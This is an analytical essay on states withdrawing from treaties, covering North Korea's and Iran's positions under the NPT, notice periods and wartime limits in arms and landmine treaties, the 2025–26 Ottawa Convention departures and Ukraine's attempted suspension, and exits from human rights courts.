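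If the NPT had contained no withdrawal clause, North Korea would probably have kept breaking its obligations while remaining a member, as it did in December 2002. The Agreed Framework broke down over late reactors, suspected enrichment and mutual distrust, not because of the clause. In the months that followed, North Korea demanded direct talks with the United States, which insisted on including the neighbouring countries. The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 seemed to confirm North Korea's fears. Its foreign ministry concluded that accepting inspections had not saved Iraq and that only a "tremendous military deterrent" could prevent an attack.

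The withdrawal clause mattered mainly for North Korea's legal obligations and bargaining position. In 1993 the three-month deadline gave North Korea leverage, and after 2003 it could bargain over returning to the treaty. In September 2005 it promised to rejoin the NPT and give up its nuclear weapons in a deal with the United States and four neighbours, but the deal soon stalled. On the commonly held view, withdrawal also ended North Korea's safeguards agreement and the IAEA's right to demand access under it. A former adviser to President Clinton told RFE/RL that North Korea was reacting to IAEA demands that might have exposed a weapons programme. That could plausibly explain the timing, although North Korea had already shown that it could keep inspectors out without leaving the treaty.

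The requirement to give reasons did not stop North Korea from withdrawing. Ahlström, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, found North Korea's arguments unpersuasive and observed that it suffered no consequences for leaving. The sanctions of 2006 came after Ahlström wrote, but they were a response to a nuclear test, not to the withdrawal.

The Security Council was mainly responsible for the lack of consequences. In February 2003 it passed the IAEA's report to a group of experts, and in April China and Russia blocked even a critical statement. Du Preez and Potter cite as obstacles North Korea's warning that it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war and the Council's split over Iraq. They also expected Pakistan, then a Council member and outside the NPT, to oppose strong action. None of these obstacles came from Article X, although the right to withdraw gave reluctant governments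 a respectable argument for not getting involved.

The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test. In Resolution 1718, the Council demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal announcement and ordered it to meet the obligations of NPT parties. The Council imposed these duties without deciding whether North Korea was still a party to the treaty. It could have done the same in 2003 if its permanent members had agreed.

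Proper notice would have made North Korea's legal position clearer. If it had announced on 10 January that it would leave on 10 April, safeguards would clearly have applied in the meantime, and the reactor restart in February would have been an undisputed breach. Most of the dispute over its membership would also have disappeared, apart from whether its reasons for leaving were good enough. That might have suited North Korea better than the other members, who would have found it harder to leave its status undecided.

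However, proper notice would probably not have changed the outcome. Most governments already treated 10 April as the effective date, so they had the full three months to respond. The Council discussed the withdrawal in a closed meeting on 9 April, and its president told reporters afterwards that the members had "expressed their concern".

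## Holding a state to account after it leaves the NPT

North Korea broke its obligations before it left the NPT, but a more careful government could build a bomb lawfully. A non-nuclear member may buy reactors, train engineers and learn to enrich uranium, all under inspection. According to the American lawyers Bunn and Rhinelander in *NPT Withdrawal*, governments have usually read the treaty as allowing such a member to make even plutonium and highly enriched uranium, provided it does not use them in weapons. The state could then give three months' notice under Article X and, once it had left, build a weapon with what it had acquired as a member. Punishing states for breaching the treaty would not stop this one, because it would have complied until it left.

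### What survives withdrawal

In 2004 Germany asked the other NPT members to confirm that the usual liability for past breaches applies to a state that leaves, as Bunn and Rhinelander (2005) report in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*. Because this liability covers only past breaches, other members could use it to demand that a former member account for plutonium it hid while it was a member, but not to stop it from making more.

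Conditions set by suppliers can also still apply after a state leaves the NPT. A country that sells a reactor normally signs a separate agreement with the buyer. If that agreement limits the reactor to peaceful use for its whole working life, the limit remains in force after the buyer withdraws.

Most safeguards lapse when a state leaves the NPT. Non-nuclear members sign comprehensive agreements with the IAEA that cover all the nuclear material in the country but last only as long as NPT membership. An older type of agreement covers only particular facilities or materials and does not depend on membership. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, have such agreements. After a withdrawal, inspectors might therefore still have access to an imported reactor but not to an enrichment plant that the state had built itself.

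Binding orders from the Security Council also remain in force after a state withdraws, because they are based on the United Nations Charter, but the Council has to agree on them first.

### The proposed remedies

Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea left the NPT, made the most ambitious proposal in a paper of January 2020. Christopher Ford, a senior American non-proliferation official until 2021, summarizes it in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*. Goldschmidt accepted that it was "impossible" to deny members the right to withdraw, and tried to make withdrawal less useful. He proposed that the Security Council adopt a binding resolution in advance, without naming any country. Whenever the IAEA found a state in breach of its safeguards agreement, inspectors would automatically gain wider powers there. If a state left the NPT, its enrichment and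 reprocessing plants would remain under "irreversible" safeguards, and it could not use any previously safeguarded material or facility for weapons.

The resolution would also define any notice of withdrawal as a threat to international peace. The Charter requires such a finding before the Council can impose sanctions or authorize force, so making it in advance would let the Council act as soon as the withdrawal took effect. Goldschmidt also offered a narrower version, which would apply only to states that the IAEA had already found in breach.

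At present, one permanent member can stop the Security Council from imposing duties on a state that leaves the NPT, as China did for North Korea. A standing resolution, adopted in advance, would put those duties in place before a state withdrew. Removing them would require a new resolution, which any other permanent member could veto. Sanctions would still require a separate vote, so China or Russia could still block them.

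Suppliers could achieve part of this without the Council. Goldschmidt wanted members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, who agree on common export rules, to sell only to states that accept irreversible safeguards. Ford suggests that the treaty's non-nuclear members negotiate fallback safeguards agreements of the older type with the IAEA, which would take effect if they left the treaty.

France proposed in 2004 that a departing state should have to return what it bought. Four years later the United States and South Korea called for a former member to return or destroy its imported material, and for all countries to end nuclear cooperation with it. These measures might not have taken much from North Korea. Bunn and Rhinelander point out that the Yongbyon reactor copied a British design that was already public, and that its uranium probably came largely from North Korean mines. Soviet assistance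 had begun in the 1950s, before the NPT. Germany wanted the restrictions it proposed to cover "know-how" as well, but scientists cannot return their training, and inspectors would struggle to check how they used it.

The most modest remedy is an automatic meeting of the Security Council. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said any notice of withdrawal should prompt a Council review. A panel of former ministers and presidents appointed by the UN Secretary-General wanted immediate inspections to check whether the departing state had complied with the treaty. An early meeting would at least use the notice period, which the Council let almost run out in North Korea's case.

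The Council adopted weak forms of several of these ideas in resolution 1887 of September 2009. It undertook to address any notice of withdrawal without delay and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing. It "urged" governments to make lasting safeguards a condition of nuclear exports and "encouraged" suppliers to secure a right to take their goods back. Ford stresses that the resolution is not binding and describes it as the only action taken on these proposals.

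### The objections

Many non-nuclear states object that such measures would change a right they relied on when they joined. Ford, who supports tougher rules, concedes that it would be odd to change the terms of a treaty for states that have already ratified it. One reply is that every UN member has also accepted the Security Council's authority over threats to peace. Another is that a state could still leave, and would lose only the military use of technology it had obtained by promising not to build weapons.

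These replies justify some remedies better than others. A condition that a buyer accepts before it receives a reactor is not retroactive, but safeguards on a plant that a country designed and built itself are harder to justify this way. Germany's proposals went furthest. One of them would have barred withdrawal by any state that "is or is alleged to be" in breach, so a hostile government could have blocked a withdrawal by making an accusation.

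The second complaint is that the burden would fall unfairly on non-nuclear states, since the five recognized nuclear powers have no comprehensive safeguards to preserve and could leave with their arsenals intact. The same five are the permanent members of the Security Council, so they would write the rules and could veto their use against a friendly state. Many countries in the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, think the five have failed to keep their promise to disarm. They do not want to give up the right to leave a treaty that became permanent in 1995.

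Ford answers that non-nuclear states benefit most from the NPT, because it keeps their neighbours from getting the bomb. That gives them good reason to value the treaty, but it does not explain why they should trust the nuclear powers to police withdrawals from it.

A state may also have good reason to leave. Ford imagines Poland or South Korea facing invasion after American security guarantees have collapsed, and thinks it would be wrong to insist that such a country stay in the treaty. In support, Ford wrongly claims that the International Court of Justice made clear in 1996 that even using nuclear weapons would be lawful when a state's survival was at stake. The court said it could not reach a definite conclusion on this. Ford's moral argument does not depend on the ruling, and it favours Goldschmidt's narrower version, which would leave a law-abiding country free to go. But that version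 would also spare a state that had kept the rules only until it was ready to build a weapon.

Bunn and Rhinelander mention a voluntary alternative, in which as many members as possible would renounce their right to withdraw until the next review conference. This would clearly not change the treaty, but states that might leave are the least likely to make such a promise.

### Why the review conferences have not acted

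NPT members meet every five years or so to review the treaty, and they seek decisions by consensus, so a few governments can block any agreement on withdrawal. Iran has an interest in keeping its own exit easy, and Ford suspects that Saudi Arabia and Turkey might want to follow if Iran left. The non-aligned countries object on principle to an agreement on withdrawal.

Ford also argues that Russia and China tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons when it mainly troubles the United States. He is a former American official writing about two rivals, but his view fits their conduct over North Korea. Both nevertheless voted for resolution 1887, so they may accept the principles as long as nothing binds their partners.

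Disputes over other subjects have hindered progress just as much. The German and French proposals of 2004 stalled because the preparatory meeting broke down over other issues. The 2015 conference failed over a plan for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 conference failed over a Ukrainian nuclear power plant under Russian occupation.

The 2026 conference ended on 22 May, also without an agreed document. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), a major reason was a sentence in the draft declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, saw no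 consensus and did not put the text forward. Viet called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime".

Ford does not expect the Council or the conferences to do better, and wants like-minded governments to pass laws that automatically impose sanctions on any state that violates the NPT and then leaves. These laws would not need Russian or Chinese consent, but they would have little effect on a state already under heavy sanctions.

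### Iran's threat to leave

Iran has hinted at withdrawal for more than twenty years. By 2005 its negotiators had sometimes suggested to European governments that Iran might follow North Korea out of the treaty if pressed too hard, and Iran repeated the threat in 2018 and 2020.

The threat became more serious in June 2025. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, Reuters). Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, but later let inspectors visit some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, while keeping them out of the bombed ones. In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again.

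In June 2026 the IAEA board demanded access to the sites and an account of Iran's near weapons-grade uranium, but did not involve the Security Council, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). It reported Iran to the Council on 9 September by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and 8 abstentions. The Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto any resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador told the board that the attacks had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible".

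Eleven days after the vote, Iranian lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to the leadership of parliament, according to the state broadcaster Press TV (*Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026). Deputy speaker Ali Nikzad said parliament was studying the international consequences and would treat the bill as urgent, debating it the day it reached the floor (Зеркало.az, *В парламенте Ирана подготовили законопроект о выходе из ДНЯО*, 2026).

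On 23 November the chairman of the national security committee in Iran's parliament, Ebrahim Azizi, said that lawmakers were ready to pass a withdrawal law as soon as the country's leadership decided to leave, according to Haqqin.az's *Иран готов экстренно выйти из ДНЯО* (2026). At the start of December Iran was still a party to the treaty and had not given notice of withdrawal. Its president, Masoud Pezeshkian, had offered in September to accept inspections as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, but talks had stalled and President Trump was expressing doubts about them (Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026).

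Preparing a withdrawal bill without passing it makes sense as a bargaining tactic. Suppose leaving would bring Iran gains of 20 and losses of 30, such as new attacks and the end of Russian and Chinese support. Other governments would lose 50, because inspections would end. Iran would do better to stay. But if the other governments see a 20 percent chance that it will leave anyway, their expected loss is 10, so they should be willing to concede up to 10 to remove the risk. A bill that parliament could pass in a day may raise their estimate of that chance, and preparing it does Iran little harm. Once Iran had left, it could no longer use the threat.

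Safeguards that continued after withdrawal would make the threat to withdraw less valuable. If they cut the other governments' loss from 50 to 20, the same 20 percent chance would be worth 4 instead of 10. Iran therefore has reason to oppose such safeguards even if it never intends to leave.

The threat is probably already less effective, because Iran keeps inspectors out of the sites that matter most. Iran warned two days before the September vote that it would retaliate, but the board still reported Iran to the Council.

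### Whether the attacks would justify withdrawal

If Iran did leave, it would have a much better case under Article X than North Korea had in 1993. Two nuclear-armed states bombed facilities under IAEA safeguards, and one of them, the United States, is a party to the NPT. The attacks clearly relate to the treaty's subject, and a war on this scale can endanger a state's supreme interests. Ford wrote that no country had yet made a serious case for leaving, but that was before the attacks.

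Critics could reply that Iran helped create the danger by failing to account for its nuclear material, but Article X, unlike the Vienna Convention's rule on changed circumstances, makes no exception for dangers of a state's own making. Critics could also ask why Iran stayed in the treaty for more than a year after the first attacks if those attacks had made membership intolerable. Iran could point to the war of 2026, which is a fairly good answer.

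Even Goldschmidt's narrower resolution would treat Iran's withdrawal notice as a threat to peace, however good Iran's reasons, because the IAEA had already found Iran in breach. The proposal has no separate rule for a state that has both violated its safeguards agreement and been attacked.

Without such a resolution, Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement would lapse at the end of the three months, and the IAEA would lose its general right to look for the near weapons-grade uranium. Returning imported equipment would help little, because Iran enriched that uranium in centrifuges it had built itself. Iran would still face the Council's resolutions from 2006 onwards, which ordered it to halt enrichment and cooperate with the IAEA. These were suspended under the 2015 nuclear deal and came back into force in 2025, but Russia and China deny that their return was valid.

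## Notice periods and wartime limits in other arms treaties

If Iran gave notice under the NPT, other governments would have three months to persuade it to stay, prepare for its departure and inspect what they could. A longer notice period would give them more time but could put the departing state at risk. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends four months' notice for such an agreement, because the fastest builders have put up a large data centre in about that time. If a country outside the agreement were catching up, members could then leave before it overtook them.

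States have given notice of withdrawal from several arms treaties, whose notice periods range from six months to two years. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory.

| Treaty | Reason required | Notice period | Notice given | Took effect |
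|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | None | 2 years | Japan, 29 December 1934 | 31 December 1936 |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Supreme interests in jeopardy | 6 months | United States, 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Supreme interests in jeopardy | 6 months | United States, 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | None | 6 months | United States, 22 May 2020 | 22 November 2020 |

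### Japan's two years' notice

The Washington treaty limited the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. The ratio for the first three was 15:15:10, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the lower figure because the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and by 1934 they were the dominant group. Japan demanded the same upper limit for every power, arguing that the ratio endangered its security. When Britain and the United States refused, Japan gave notice.

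Under Article XXIII of the treaty, as it appears in a copy held by the National Library of New Zealand, notice from one power ended the treaty for all five, and they then had to meet within a year. They met in London in December 1935. Japan repeated its demand there and walked out in January. Britain, France and the United States then signed a new treaty that limited battleship guns to 14 inches. It allowed 16-inch guns if Japan did not accept the limit by April 1937, and Japan did not accept it.

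Japan and Britain both used the two-year notice period to prepare. Japan had begun designing the Yamato class, the largest battleships ever built, shortly before it gave notice. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the old treaty ended. Because a battleship took about four years to build, nobody could gain a decisive lead quickly. But the treaty had no inspectors, and Japan kept the size of its new ships and their 18-inch guns secret.

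### Three American departures

President George W. Bush justified leaving the ABM Treaty by pointing to hostile states and terrorists that were seeking weapons of mass destruction and the missiles to deliver them. His justification had little to do with Russia, the treaty partner. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. During the notice period the two governments negotiated a short treaty, signed in May 2002, that required each to cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012.

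The six months' notice before the United States left the ABM Treaty passed calmly. The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 agreement to ban multiple warheads on land-based missiles. START II had never come into force, and Russia's parliament had made it conditional on the United States staying in the ABM Treaty. The United States started building interceptor silos in Alaska the same week. In 2018 Putin unveiled several weapons designed to evade missile defences and blamed the American withdrawal for them, although one, a hypersonic glider, grew out of Soviet-era work.

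The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its withdrawal clause resembles those of several other arms treaties, according to an analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply. Russia showed the missile's launch canister to foreign officers the following January, but the Americans replied that a display could not prove the missile's range.

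When the United States gave notice of withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in February 2019, it also suspended its own obligations, citing an alleged Russian breach. Russia then suspended its obligations, so the treaty restrained neither country during the six-month notice period, although it remained in force. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001 and did not resume during the notice period. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched missile of a type it had banned. Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine in November 2024.

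The United States said it left Open Skies because Russia was restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. European allies shared the complaint but wanted the Americans to stay. The treaty requires a conference 30 to 60 days after a notice of withdrawal, and the members held one in July 2020, but it did not change the American decision. The withdrawal took effect less than three weeks after Joe Biden, who had opposed it, won the presidential election. With a one-year notice period, Biden could have revoked the notice after his inauguration. His administration later decided not to rejoin.

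Russia asked the remaining members to guarantee they would not pass their photographs to the United States. It was not satisfied with their replies and left in December 2021, two months before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The treaty is still in force for the others, but they can no longer fly over Russia, the country they most wanted to observe.

None of the four departing states changed its mind during the notice period. That does not prove persuasion is useless, because a list of completed departures leaves out every state that did. North Korea, for example, suspended its first NPT notice after talks, and the United States took back its notice under the Warsaw Convention. But in these four cases, the disagreement was years old by the time the state gave notice, and a few more months of discussion were unlikely to settle it.

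### Clauses that delay exit during war

The landmine convention, signed in Ottawa in 1997, forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. Article 20 allows a state to withdraw on six months' notice with a full explanation. The law professor Duncan Hollis, in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2025), notes that the explanation is "not a high bar". The wartime limit is stricter. A state engaged in an armed conflict when the six months end remains bound until the conflict is over, whether or not its enemy belongs to the treaty.

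The 2008 convention on cluster munitions has a similar clause. The 2017 nuclear ban treaty goes further, combining the supreme-interests test with twelve months' notice and a wartime delay that applies to any armed conflict, including a civil war unrelated to nuclear weapons. No state has tried to leave the treaty, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

These clauses stop a government from dropping a humanitarian rule in the middle of a war, but they also give it a reason to leave the treaty before one starts. Suppose a state sees a 10 percent chance of war. Fighting the whole war without mines would do it 60 units of harm, and going without them for only the first six months would do 10. Leaving the treaty would do 4 units of harm to its reputation, whenever it left.

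Under an ordinary six-month clause, the state could wait and give notice only if war came. It would then lose 14 in all, so the expected loss from waiting is only 1.4. With a wartime delay, it would lose 60 if war came, for an expected loss of 6, so it does better to leave now and lose 4.

Strict clauses may also put states off joining. Robert Kolb, a law professor in Geneva, raises this possibility in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). A country that fears an enemy outside the treaty might not want to accept a ban it cannot withdraw from once attacked.

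### The departures of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania was the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention. Its parliament voted to withdraw in July 2024, citing the threat from Russia, and the government gave notice that September. Russia has used cluster munitions extensively in Ukraine and never joined the convention. Humanitarian organizations and other members protested, but Lithuania left on 6 March 2025. In August 2026, Yusupov warned in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* of new threats that states would acquire cluster munitions.

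Twelve days after Lithuania's exit, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine convention as well (Counter-IED Report's *Poland and Baltic states want to exit landmine treaty*). Finland's prime minister announced a similar plan in April. The three Baltic states gave formal notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. All five border Russia, which has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine and has not joined the convention.

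Other governments and campaigners objected during the six months. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) counts at least 22 member states that expressed concern, along with the UN Secretary-General and more than 100 Nobel laureates. At least 80,000 Europeans signed a petition. The *Final report* (2025) of the convention's annual meeting that December records that the five departing states, still members, attended. The meeting expressed "regret" at their decisions. New Zealand, speaking also for four Latin American countries, complained that this was too weak, according to Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026).

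All five withdrawals from the Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines took effect: those of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. Abramson describes them as the largest group of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, and reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start making mines again. The United States, which never joined the convention, also loosened its limits on mines in December 2025.

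These states left while they were at peace, as the numerical example predicts. They also had a practical reason to act early, because an army needs time to buy mines, train with them and plan where to lay them. Some critics doubt that military usefulness was the main motive. The Loop's *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?* argues that the governments mostly wanted to show Russia how much they would endure to resist an invasion, by accepting the danger that mines laid at home pose to their own citizens.

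### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the ban

Ukraine, which joined the landmine convention in 2006, was more than three years into Russia's full-scale invasion when its president signed a decree on withdrawing in June 2025. A withdrawal would not have taken effect until the fighting ended. In July, the government instead told the United Nations that it had decided "to suspend the operation" of the convention. The one-sentence notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *C.N.385.2025.TREATIES-XXVI.5* (2025), cited the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties without naming an article.

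The legislation behind the notice relied on Article 62, the rule on fundamental changes of circumstances. Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, lawyers at Ukraine's defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, set out the case in the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025). They accept that war alone is not enough, because the convention is meant to apply in wartime. Ukraine claims that it faces something much worse than an ordinary war. Russia has broken the security assurances it gave in 1994 and, Ukraine alleges, intends to destroy the Ukrainian state and nation. The lawyers present the suspension as temporary, since Ukraine says it will comply again when the threat has passed.

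Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, in *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"* (2025), reply that the treaty's members promised "never under any circumstances" to use mines. They argue that Ukraine knew it might have to fight a war, though it may not have foreseen this one. They add that the Vienna Convention leaves aside the effects of an outbreak of hostilities, so Ukraine cannot use the convention's Article 62 to escape a treaty about the conduct of war.

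Kolb is more sympathetic, arguing that Article 62 rules out only changes that the parties actually foresaw, not all those they could have foreseen. Ukraine may have agreed to the ban on the assumption that it would never face an invader free to use mines against it. Kolb still concludes that Ukraine could not suspend its obligations at once, because the Vienna Convention requires it to notify the other parties and let them object. If suspension counts as a milder form of withdrawal, the wartime delay applies to it too.

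The critics have the better argument. The drafters of Article 20 expected that a state at war would want to drop the ban, and wrote the delay to prevent it. A right to suspend in wartime would make the delay pointless. *States Parties Affirm*, published by the aid organization Norwegian People's Aid, lists Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia among the states that formally objected. At the December meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, the members declared that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation".

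That declaration has not settled what happens on the battlefield. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* cited signs that Ukrainian forces had continued to use mines since 2024 and that people in Ukraine were making them, which it said would be clear violations if confirmed. Hollis had predicted that other members would condemn Ukraine but, given its situation, probably tolerate limited use. No court has an obvious role, and few governments want to punish a country for how it resists an invasion.

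### Why departures cluster

Zavorotko and Plotnikov call the five withdrawals "arguably the last straw" for Ukraine. Ukrainian officials could see that friendly governments, none of them under attack, had decided they could not safely keep the ban. One departure can make the next easier by showing that the political consequences are bearable. Lithuania had already tested the political reaction by leaving the cluster munitions ban before it and its neighbours moved to leave the landmine ban.

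All six governments were reacting to the same threat, and four of them coordinated their decision, so the sequence does not prove that one exit caused another. States far from Russia have not withdrawn, and Norway, which borders Russia, has stayed in. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined the convention in 2025. Lebanon joined in 2026 despite fighting on its territory, according to NPA's *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Geneva, 15-18 June 2026* (2026). In early December the convention had 162 members, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), only four fewer than before the departures.

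The link between one withdrawal and the next was more direct in treaties that included both the United States and Russia. The American exit from the ABM Treaty broke a condition that Russia had attached to START II. After the United States left Open Skies, Russia could no longer fly over American territory, but European members could still fly over Russia and their photographs might reach Washington. Each American exit changed what Russia got from the remaining arrangement, whereas Estonia's withdrawal from the landmine convention did not change what Finland or Ukraine got from that treaty.

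A run of departures can also be a sensible response to an outdated treaty. Hollis cites a 1935 labour convention that barred women from underground mining. It had 98 members at its peak, but 30 had left by 2024 as attitudes to women's work changed. The International Labour Organization agreed to abolish it. Governments leaving the landmine ban have not made that kind of argument, and Ukraine says it still shares the convention's aims.

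This makes the landmine departures more troubling, because governments abandoned the ban when it began to constrain them. A promise not to use mines is easy to keep when no invasion seems likely. Ukraine's record is better than this suggests, because it backed away from the ban only after the full-scale invasion. While already fighting Russian-backed forces in the east, it reported reducing its stockpile from about 5.6 million mines in 2015 to 3.4 million in 2020, although it had missed its 2010 deadline for destroying them all.

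### Open exit or hidden breach

The five states that left lawfully at least announced their withdrawal, gave reasons and remained bound for six months, so other governments had a chance to argue with them. A secret stockpile would have given those governments no such chance, and its discovery might have made members suspect each other. Hidden conduct helped end the INF Treaty, which collapsed after the United States and Russia spent years arguing over whether a missile existed and how far it could fly.

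Leaving a treaty openly also has drawbacks. It can weaken the stigma attached to a weapon more than violating the treaty and denying it, because a government that hides its mines still concedes that it should not have them. Withdrawal also ends the treaty duties to destroy stocks and clear minefields, and mines laid after a lawful withdrawal are as dangerous to farmers as mines laid in breach. Other members can still ask Ukraine to account for its mines because it remains bound, but they no longer have that right with Poland.

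The effect of the withdrawals on casualties is still unknown. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The withdrawals cannot explain that figure, because the first took effect only in the last days of the year.

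## Leaving international courts and human rights bodies to escape accountability

When the United States left the INF Treaty, Russia could respond by building the same missiles, but members of a human rights treaty have no equivalent response when a state leaves. Each state promises the others that it will respect the rights of people under its own control, and the remaining members gain nothing by mistreating their own citizens. The people who lose protection have no say in the decision, and the officials who make it are often the ones whose conduct a court is examining.

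Many withdrawals from international courts and human rights bodies are attempts to escape judgment. But international judges also overrule elected governments on matters such as migration and punishment, so some withdrawals are disputes about who should decide those matters.

A government can leave the whole treaty, as Trinidad and Tobago left the American Convention on Human Rights. It can stay in the treaty and reject only its court, as Peru tried to do in 1999. It can also accept the court but stop individuals from bringing cases, as five African states have done. Ending individual petitions may leave a court with very little to do, even though it seems the mildest step, because governments rarely sue one another over human rights.

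### A covenant with no way out

North Korea's attempt to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997 began with a resolution by a UN sub-commission of experts. According to Evatt's *Democratic People's Republic of Korea and the ICCPR* (1998), the experts voted 13 to 9 on 21 August for a text that mentioned reports of mass internment and asked North Korea for a compliance report that was almost ten years overdue. In its notice of withdrawal, dated two days later, North Korea cited self-defence, pointing to American and South Korean military exercises. In later letters it said that it had no quarrel with the covenant, would go on guaranteeing all the rights in it, and would reconsider withdrawing only if the UN withdrew the resolution. It seems to have wanted a concession more than it wanted to leave, as with the NPT four years earlier.

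The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 26* (1997), which rejected North Korea's withdrawal from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, contrasts the covenant with treaties of a "temporary character", which carry an implied right to withdraw. Under the covenant, people keep their protection even if their state breaks up. The committee did agree with North Korea that the sub-commission should not have asked for the overdue report.

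North Korea resumed reporting in 2000, but a UN inquiry found in 2014 that it was committing crimes against humanity, including in its prison camps. The bar on withdrawal had more effect on the Netherlands. In 1987 the committee ruled that the covenant's equality article also covers social security, which required considerable changes to Dutch benefits law. Evatt reports that the government considered leaving but dropped the idea after legal advice that it could not. A ban on withdrawal seems to work best on governments that already take the law seriously.

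### Peru and the all-or-nothing rule

In May 1999 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Peru to retry four Chileans whom anonymous military judges had convicted of treason. In July President Alberto Fujimori's government withdrew its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, with immediate effect, but stayed in the American Convention. Two other cases were pending. One came from a television owner who had lost his citizenship after his station reported on abuses by the intelligence service. The other came from three constitutional judges whom Congress had dismissed after they opposed a third term for Fujimori.

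In September 1999, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that Peru could not withdraw from the court's jurisdiction while remaining a party to the American Convention on Human Rights. The convention has no provision for withdrawing acceptance of the court alone, so a state that wants to leave its jurisdiction must leave the whole treaty, on one year's notice. Otherwise, a government could accept the court's jurisdiction and then withdraw to avoid a particular case.

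Fujimori's government ignored the ruling, but that government fell in November 2000 and its successor returned to the court within months. The court's 2001 ruling against Peru's amnesty laws helped make it possible for Peruvian judges to convict Fujimori in 2009 over two massacres.

The disadvantage of this rule is that a government with a grievance against the court must leave the treaty as well. Venezuela gave notice that it was leaving in September 2012. *The African States' Practice of Withdrawal* (Zuccari, 2026) lists that notice among withdrawals meant as criticism of a tribunal. A year later, Venezuelans lost the protection of both the convention and the court.

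In 1993 the Privy Council in London, then the highest court for several Caribbean countries, including Trinidad and Tobago, ruled that executing a prisoner after more than five years on death row would probably be inhuman. Petitions to international bodies could use up much of that time. In May 1998 Trinidad gave notice that it would leave the American Convention on Human Rights. It also left the protocol that lets individuals petition the UN Human Rights Committee, then rejoined at once with a reservation that excluded petitions from prisoners under sentence of death.

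The UN Human Rights Committee held Trinidad and Tobago's reservation invalid in 1999 because it gave prisoners on death row less protection than everyone else. Trinidad then left the Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 2000, and all its residents lost the right to petition the committee. The committee's reasoning was sound in principle, but the result left almost everyone worse off than the reservation would have.

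### Ending individual petitions in Africa

The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights hears cases from individuals and campaign groups only if their state has made a separate declaration allowing them. Twelve states had done so by 2025. Rwanda withdrew its declaration in 2016, Tanzania in 2019, Benin and Côte d'Ivoire in 2020, and Tunisia in March 2025.

When Rwanda withdrew its declaration, the court was about to hear the case of Victoire Ingabire, an imprisoned opposition leader. Rwanda said it withdrew because a fugitive convicted of taking part in the 1994 genocide had also been able to bring a case. The court ruled that states may withdraw such a declaration because making one is optional, but it required one year's notice and kept all the cases already filed. In 2017 it found that Rwanda had violated Ingabire's freedom of expression.

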